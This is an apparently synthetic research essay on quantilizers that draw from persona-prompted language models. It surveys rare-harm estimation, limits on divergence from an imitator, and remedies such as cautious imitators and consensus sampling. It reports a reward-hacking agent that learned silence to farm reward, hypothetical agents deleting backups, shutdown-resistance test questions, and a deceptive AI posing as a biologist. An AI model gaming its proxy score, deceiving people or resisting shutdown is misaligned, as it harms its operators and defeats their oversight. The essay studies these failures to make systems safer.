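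Their own method uses only the original model. It generates many replies at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished replies by how likely each seems to become harmful. It copies replies in sparsely filled groups and drops some from crowded ones, then adjusts the replies' weights so that every group keeps its total probability. This way, more of the computing time goes to replies that might become harmful. On the same three categories, the method reduced the errors to between 14% and 26%.

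The method works less well for rarer events. In a test with a small story-writing model, where toxic stories occurred about 1.2 times in 100,000, the average estimate over 40 runs was within 5% of the reference rate. But the standard deviation between runs was larger than the rate itself, so a single run was unreliable. The method does let researchers reuse the samples if they later change their definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, their reused samples gave estimates within about 14% of the new reference rates, while the importance-sampling methods were about 60% off. Reusing samples would be useful for a quantilizer, because people may recognize some harms only after they have seen them.

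### Rare actions in long tasks

Importance sampling gets harder as outputs get longer, because the weight p(x)/r(x) is a product with one factor for each token. If the two models' probabilities differ by only 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight reaches about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. An agent's record of commands and reasoning can be much longer than that. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason in writing before answering. Their method also needs access to the model's weights, so outside researchers can't use it on most of the strongest models.

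Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied the problem with agents in mind, including one that deletes a company's database by chance, with no malicious instruction. They point out that the method used by Angell and colleagues needs examples of the harmful behavior to start, and that collecting them may take a huge number of samples. Yang and Mittal's own method needs no such examples, although someone still has to define the event.

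They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. It was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million that involved particular tokens appearing in the text. After training, 95% of runs with 128 samples typically gave estimates within a factor of about 16 of the true value. But these were simple events in models with roughly 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Nobody has verified estimates of probabilities this small for the decisions of a capable agent.

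These methods can only search for harms that someone has defined. For instance, they can show whether a persona makes the server agent less likely to delete the backups, but not whether it prevents harms the tester hasn't thought of.

The formula also gives a way to compare two prompts with little compute. A researcher could collect harmful outputs from the model without a persona, then compute how probable the same outputs are when the persona comes first. If the persona makes them a tenth as likely on average, it cuts the harm rate tenfold, provided that the default model can produce every harmful output the persona can. This works best when the outputs are short commands. In long replies, the persona may only change the phrasing, which makes the original wording improbable even though the model still does the same harm.

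### Rare prompts and rare samples

A harmful output may be rare because few prompts lead to it, or because a given prompt leads to it only occasionally. Once a developer fixes the persona and the task, only the variation between samples affects the quantilizer. Variation between prompts matters when the developer is choosing a wording or using the same persona for many tasks.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues studied both. They gave each prompt an elicitation probability, p, the chance that one sampled output shows a given behavior. They found that the highest value of −log(−log p) rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted the line to the ten highest values in a small test and extended it. For example, if the riskiest of 100 prompts has a probability of 1 in a million and the riskiest of 1,000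 has 1 in 10,000, the line predicts about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000.

For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of a fixed harmful sentence, which is much easier to compute than the probability of any harmful reply.

In another experiment, the closest to a direct test of personas, Jones and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in 21 fields, such as medicine, law and sales, with 15 tones, including patient, practical and authoritative. The same model then answered 107 two-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. In one question, it had to choose between resisting a temporary shutdown and accepting it. For each system prompt, the researchers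 computed the exact probability of the bad option, so they could detect changes too small to show up in ordinary sampling.

Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. But they don't report how the probability varied with tone or field, and they had no condition without a system prompt. The experiment therefore shows that one can measure small probabilities across very many roles, but not whether a patient or careful assistant is safer. Two-choice questions also leave out rare actions that nobody listed, and the model's answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

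*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often 12 models gave extremely long or repetitive replies to random prompts generated from another model's vocabulary. Changing which model supplied the vocabulary changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nemotron model, the estimated chance of an extremely long reply fell from 54.5% to 0.93%. The ten open models were run with greedy decoding, so their results describe rare prompts rather than rare samples. They still show that a harm rate averaged over prompts means little unless the researcher also says where the prompts came from.

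### The nearest evidence on personas

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) compared the worst replies from base models of three sizes, with and without a prompted character. The character prompt contained 14 example conversations featuring a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The plain version had only one example, to show the format of a conversation. Paid participants tried to make the models behave badly and chose the more harmful of two replies at each turn. The researchers then scored the worst reply in each conversation.

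Models prompted with fourteen conversations were not significantly harder for volunteers to provoke into harmful replies than plain models. In earlier tests by the same group, which used fixed questions, this prompt had reduced harm. The difference suggests that a prompt can improve typical replies without changing the worst ones. But the volunteers varied their messages to search for harmful replies, so the experiment tested resistance to attack more than variation between samples. The lack of effect is more discouraging because fourteen conversations are much stronger evidence of a character than a one-line persona.

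In another version, Ganguli and colleagues drew 16 replies from the prompted model, ranked them by a harmlessness score, and showed the volunteers the two best. This version was the hardest to provoke into harmful replies at every model size, though it often avoided harm by being evasive. The prompt and underlying model were unchanged, so the improvement came from selecting by the score. Selecting by a quantilizer's proxy score, which leaves out some harms, could instead make harm more likely.

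More recent work raises doubts about whether a persona prompt produces a realistic range of behavior. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a fine-tuned model with a given persona usually chose the same answer every time the researchers asked a survey question. Changing superficial features of the prompt, such as whether the persona came in the system message or the user message, made the answers vary more. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) sampled 30 judgments about each everyday inference, using a different persona each time, and still found less variation than among people.

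This is a problem for the view that a persona selects from a population of authors. Careful experts disagree, so samples from a population of them should disagree too. If the model nearly always gives one answer, its rare outputs may be accidents of sampling or effects of other learned patterns, rather than the rare choices of careful people. In that case, human good sense would offer no assurance about them. However, survey answers differ greatly from an agent's actions, and long outputs leave more room for variation.

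### A test that would settle the question

The central comparison needs four conditions: no persona, neutral text as long as the persona prompts, a careful expert and an ethical advisor. The neutral text, which might describe the history of the server's building, shows how much any added text changes the model's behavior. Only a difference beyond that would count as an effect of the persona. The persona prompts should not mention the harms being tested, because a model told "Never delete backups" might keep them only because of that rule, not because of the persona.

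Each task should have a proxy score that leaves out a known harm, and a program should be able to check both. On the server task, the score is the space freed, and the program checks whether the only backups still exist. A task better suited to the ethical advisor might have an agent sell subscriptions, with the number of sales as the score and false statements about the price as the harm. Automatic checks avoid false alarms, which could otherwise outnumber the real cases when harm is rare. If a task needs a human or model judge, the judge should see only the actions, because a reply in a careful tone may seem safer than it is.

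The paired comparisons by Ji and colleagues provide a partial model for this design. A test for quantilizers would also keep the harm label and proxy score of every sample. Researchers could then find each condition's own top 1%, calculate what share of it is harmful, and repeat this for other values of q. They should also measure how well the top outputs do the intended job, since a persona that always asks permission and never frees any space would be safe but useless.

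The number of samples needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving in the rate of harmful, high-scoring outputs, the researchers would need about 50 such outputs without the persona and 25 with it. If these outputs occur once in 10,000 samples without the persona, each condition would need roughly 500,000 samples. Four conditions would take two million, fewer than Angell and colleagues drew from each of their models. But if the rate is one in 10 million, each condition would need 500 million samples, and the researchers would have to use importance sampling or a similar method. They should first check that method against ordinary sampling on more common harms.

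Variation between wordings could be a bigger obstacle. Suppose the harm rates for different wordings of the same persona typically differ from their average by a factor of ten in either direction. Even if the researchers knew each wording's rate exactly, they would need about 170 wordings per condition to detect a halving, but only about 16 to detect a tenfold change. A first test should therefore look for large effects. The neutral text needs as many versions as the personas, and every condition should use the same wordings of the task. If the researchers pick the safest persona prompt, they should measure it again on new samples, because the lowest of many estimates is probably too low.

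Running the test on both a base model and its fine-tuned version would also help separate the three views. If a persona selects a demonstrator, the careful expert prompt should reduce high-scoring harm in both models. If a persona strengthens what fine-tuning taught, the prompt should reduce that harm only in the fine-tuned model. If a persona changes only the voice, the prompt should reduce that harm in the fine-tuned model no more than the neutral text does.

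## What remains of the safety guarantee when the demonstrator is imagined

The 1/q bound still holds when the base distribution comes from a persona prompt, but only relative to the prompted model. It doesn't limit harm relative to the careful expert the prompt describes, unless the model does harm about as rarely as that expert would.

### The gap between the person and the model

Suppose a real systems administrator would delete a company's only backups once in 100,000 tries. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that drew from this person's actual behavior would delete them at most 0.1% of the time. Now suppose that a model prompted to be this administrator deletes them with an additional probability of 1 in 1,000. The base distribution's harm rate is then 0.101%, and the ceiling rises to about 10%. In general, if the person's harm rate is h and the imitation adds ε:

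quantilizer's harm rate ≤ (h + ε)/q

Nearly all of the 10% comes from ε. Describing an even more careful person would barely help, because the ceiling would still be 10% if that person never made the mistake.

### Why closeness to an imitator is not enough

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning, where the penalty for drifting from the earlier, imitative model usually depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions over actions, P and Q:

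KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln[P(a)/Q(a)]

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average amount of evidence that an action drawn from P gives for P over Q. It is zero if the distributions are identical and infinite if P ever produces an action that Q never does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A quantilizer's cap also limits its divergence from the base distribution to ln(1/q), or 4.6 nats at q = 0.01.

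Cohen and colleagues use a coin example to show what such a limit can miss. Suppose the trusted person's coin never lands heads, and the imitator's coin lands heads once in 1,000 tosses. KL(person‖imitator) is only 0.001 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual measure. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes produces heads and the person never does.

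If deleting the backups gets the best score and has a probability of 0.001 under the base distribution, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 deletes them 10% of the time, and one with q = 0.001 deletes them every time.

Ordinary training doesn't close this gap. Learning to predict human text lowers KL(person‖model), which heavily penalizes a model for giving too little probability to things people do but barely penalizes it for giving a small probability to something they never do.

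### What an imitator can't rule out

The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express and gives simpler ones more weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that when something happens for the first time, there is a way of acting that earns nearly the highest possible score and has a limited KL divergence from the imitator. The limit depends mainly on how briefly the score and the new event can be described. It does not depend on how safe the demonstrator was or how much data the imitator learned from.

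The reason is that every hypothesis about how the person acts has a twin in which the person acts that way until the new event and then does whatever maximizes the score. Both have made the same predictions so far, so earlier data can't favor either one. The twin is less probable only because its description is longer. If it takes n extra bits, the twins together keep at least about 1/2ⁿ of the imitator's probability. An optimizer can then find and amplify that share.

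More data helps very slowly, because simple new events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

How much this matters for a quantilizer depends on n. With ten extra bits, the twins would have a share of about 1 in 1,000, the same as the gap in the server example. But a strategy for maximizing a score probably takes far more than ten bits to describe. At 100 bits, the guaranteed share is about 1 in 10³⁰, which stays negligible even after a quantilizer with q = 0.01 multiplies it by up to 100. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a single choice at that setting is dangerous.

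A long task is riskier if the quantilizer chooses each step separately. If each choice can make an action up to 100 times as likely, then 100 steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100¹⁰⁰ times as likely, which is more than enough to make a sequence with negligible probability likely. Choosing one complete plan at the start keeps the factor at 100, but the agent then can't adapt to what it finds.

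Replacing KL divergence with another measure could make things worse. Total variation distance, for example, limits the total probability an optimizer may move. Cohen and colleagues prove that under this limit, only actions with the best possible score become more likely, even if the base distribution is a perfect copy of the trusted person. If the optimizer may move 1% of the probability and deleting the backups scores best, it can put the full 1% on deleting them. Under a KL limit or a quantilizer's cap, an action that was impossible before stays impossible, so the weak point is the imitation.

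### The teacher who fell silent

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. The model wrote a student's side of a conversation, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's side. After each student reply, a separate program rewarded the agent with a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The agent could diverge from Mixtral's own version of the teacher by at most 10 or 20 nats in total per conversation.

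With a 20-nat allowance, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Silence took so few tokens that these rewards accumulated quickly, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more of them. It used much of its allowance on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself was likely to continue them. With 10 nats, the teacher also moved toward silence but couldn't keep the conversation empty.

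A quantilizer that picked from the best 1 in 22,000 conversations would have a divergence of roughly 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They did not check this against the training text, but if they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the model while moving further than that from the people the model had learned from.

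The change made the conversations worse. GPT-3.5 preferred the original teacher to the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agent in 89%. When the conversation was twice as long but the allowance stayed the same, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as before and the 20-nat agent was silent more often.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can steer an imitator into simple behavior that people would rarely show. It does not test whether the highest-scoring strategies are simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its score. The harm was mild, and there were only seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. An allowance of 10 nats is also much looser than the 4.6 nats of a quantilizer with q = 0.01. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with a quantilizer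 or a persona prompt.

In the LessWrong discussion *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objected that staying close to a trusted person's behavior works only until someone wants the AI to do what that person couldn't. Another replied that if past rewards are a good enough guide to a new situation, past normal behavior probably is too. The first disagreed, because one can recognize a cure for malaria as good without being able to say what normal steps would lead to it. Quantilizers have this problem, since an unusual but excellent plan may be as improbable under the base distribution as a disastrous one.

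### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is to use an imitator that underestimates. It comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. The imitator keeps every model of the person that remains reasonably plausible, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. The results usually add up to less than 100%, and the imitator asks the person for help with the remaining probability. In the server example, it might work like this:

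| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear temporary files | 80% | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Compress old logs | 19.8% | 24.99% | 30% | 19.8% |
| Delete the backups | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | | 10.2% |

If the correct model of the person is among those kept, no action can be more likely under the imitator than under the person. The harm added by imitation, ε, is then at most zero, and the original ceiling of 0.1% applies again. This holds only if the quantilizer counts asking for help as part of the base distribution. Deleting that row and rescaling the others to 100% would make some actions more likely than they are under the person.

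The requests for help become rarer over time. The sum of the cubes of their probabilities, over all future decisions, is finite. This still allows many requests: if the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of decisions, there would be about 200 requests in the first 10,000 decisions.

Nobody has a practical version of this imitator. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might approximate it, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the collection covers all the important possibilities.

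Another problem with an imagined demonstrator is that there is nobody to ask when the models disagree. A developer could ask a real administrator instead, but that person's answers would then define the base distribution, and the persona would only fill in the easy cases. The developer also cannot check that the correct model of the "careful expert" is among those kept, because the description fits many people who would act differently from one another.

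*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that can run on existing models. It draws a candidate from one of several models at random and is more likely to accept it if the other models also give it a high probability. If it has accepted nothing after R attempts, it gives no answer. For a chosen number s of models, the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models, even if nobody knows which those are. If R = 5 and that average is 1 in 100,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 that draws from this method's outputs has at most a 0.5% chance of producing an unsafe output.

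In a small test, two image sources were ordinary and a third hid a credit card number in every picture. Picking a source at random would have returned a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned no such pictures for 30 prompts, and with R = 4 it always gave an answer. The test was easy because the third source produced only pictures that the other two were very unlikely to produce.

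Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little on long replies, so the method would often give no answer. Overlap is more likely for yes-or-no decisions and other short outputs, so the method is more promising for an agent's commands than for its written plans. Running it on one model with several persona prompts would be cheaper than using several models. But the guarantee depends on how safe the safest prompts are, and these prompts could easily share a fault because they all rely on the same training.

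### A position no expert has been in

A language model was probably trained on thousands of descriptions of how people cleared space on a server. None of those people worked at machine speed in hundreds of copies, with a second program picking the most effective of their 1,000 drafts. So when a prompt tells an AI agent to be a careful expert, the model has to extrapolate from what experts have done to what one would do in the agent's position.

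The new situation may also be easy to describe, as in "the administrator is an AI agent", and Cohen and colleagues' result gives the least protection in such cases. And there may be no correct answer for the model to approximate. A developer can hold back some recorded demonstrations and check how well the imitator predicts them. With an imagined expert, the nearest equivalent is to have real experts do the same tasks, which would reveal errors in common actions but probably not in rare ones.

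In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter are more optimistic about imitation without further optimization. They argue that an AI that took control of humanity and let it die out would be a very poor imitation of any human, and that a capable imitator would very rarely make such a basic mistake. This is compatible with the 2024 result, which concerns an optimizer that searches for the imitator's rare mistakes. A quantilizer lies between the imitator and the optimizer, and gets closer to the optimizer as q shrinks. Their argument relies partly on the fact that no human has ever controlled humanity, but that may be because nobody has been able to.

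Even accurate imitation could be risky. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a model trained on human writing plausibly picks up human drives such as self-preservation. They propose a predictor that has no goals and estimates only whether statements are true. It could serve as a guardrail inside an agent. For example, a quantilizer might use it to estimate whether each candidate action would cause a serious loss, and so depend less on the imagined person's character.

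### More capability, more danger

Adam Jermyn, who proposed the good-person prompt, argued in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that a quantilizer offers little advantage over the language model it draws from. At q = 1, it returns a single sample, which is unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Jermyn thinks both ways of getting better results from it increase the danger.

A persona prompt can describe a more capable person. A brilliant biologist might invent something very beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics easier. Hubinger and colleagues note that a predictor can go beyond the people it has seen, because it may predict that more capable people will exist in the future, though it still can't go beyond what any conceivable human could do. Such a prediction has less evidence behind it, so the gap between it and what that person would actually do may well be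 larger.

The other way is to lower q. The quantilizer might then pick the same biologist on the best day of his life, or a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist. It might also pick something that isn't human at all, such as a deceptive AI pretending to be a good biologist. Suppose such a character writes one plan in 100,000 with the ordinary prompt and one in 10,000 with the prompt for an extremely capable person. If its plans always score best, the quantilizer picks one this often:

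| Prompt | q = 0.01 | q = 0.001 | q = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good person | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| A good and extremely capable person | 1% | 10% | 100% |

Lowering q also takes a lot of computing power. Picking the best of 1,000 samples gives only about ten bits of selection, and each further bit doubles the number of samples needed. Jermyn expects that training a bigger model would usually be a better use of that computing power.

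The argument is weaker if the strange characters don't score well, because then selection doesn't favor them. Cohen and Hutter also give a reason to doubt that these characters would be very dangerous. A model imitating a person who writes about a superintelligent AI can only produce what that writer could have thought of, and no writer knows how to take over the world. But deleting backups or falsifying a report takes no superhuman ability, so a model imitating a human author's deceptive AI could still do serious damage.

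In the comments on *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, one reader replied that Jermyn had made the wrong comparison. Quantilizers are meant to be safer than systems that aren't based on imitation, when the base distribution is safe and the task needs only light selection. In the server example, an unrestrained maximizer always deletes the backups, so even a quantilizer with a 10% ceiling on harm is much safer. But a developer who already has the prompted model could simply use one of its samples, with a harm rate of 0.1%, so the quantilizer is worth using only if its better results justify the added risk. The reader expected this trade-off to matter less than a base distribution that was unsafe from the start, which is also the weakness of an imagined demonstrator.

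Another reader pointed out that the guarantee requires a limit on the hidden cost that the proxy score leaves out. Jermyn agreed and doubted that any useful limit exists. The cap on the probability of harm survives without one, but the bound on expected cost may become useless. This matters more when the demonstrator is imagined. If the person's average hidden cost is k, the worst possible cost is C, and the imitation shifts at most ε of the probability to worse actions, then:

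quantilizer's expected cost ≤ (k + ε × C)/q

With a real demonstrator, k may be small because people who could cause a catastrophe almost never do. With an imagined one, even a tiny ε can make the bound enormous if C is large enough. Persona-based quantilizers therefore make more sense for tasks where the worst outcome does limited harm, such as losing a company's backups, than for tasks that could lead to an engineered pandemic, where the harm may be unlimited for practical purposes.

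A third reader suggested raising capability gradually by training the model on its own better outputs, so that the standard for a "pretty good biologist" rises over time. The developer would then never have to ask for an extraordinary person. Jermyn thought this was better than asking for a superhuman directly, but that a smooth path from an average human could still end at a very dangerous model.

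### How the three views change the gap

If a persona selects a demonstrator, the gap comes mainly from the unwanted authors who also fit the description. In the earlier example with careful and careless authors, the harm rate was 0.01% for the careful authors and 0.58% for the prompted mixture. At q = 0.01, the ceiling is 1% for the careful authors alone and 58% for the mixture. More evidence about the author would narrow this gap in familiar situations but would help less in new ones, where even the right author's behavior is a guess.

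If training determines the model's conduct, the gap is the difference between the default model's harm rate and the expert's, and rewording the persona can't shrink it. But the gap would be easier to study, because a harm rate carefully measured for the default model would apply to every persona close to it. On the other views, each new prompt would need its own test. It is risky to assume that one measurement covers similar personas, because Angell and colleagues measured large differences between rewordings of the same request, although they reworded requests for harm, not personas.

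If a persona strengthens what fine-tuning taught, the gap in harm between the prompted model and a real expert varies with the kind of harm. The gap could even be negative for a danger that developers trained against, meaning the model would be safer than the expert. An average over all harms would hide this variation, and the quantilizer would select from whichever harmful actions scored well on the proxy.
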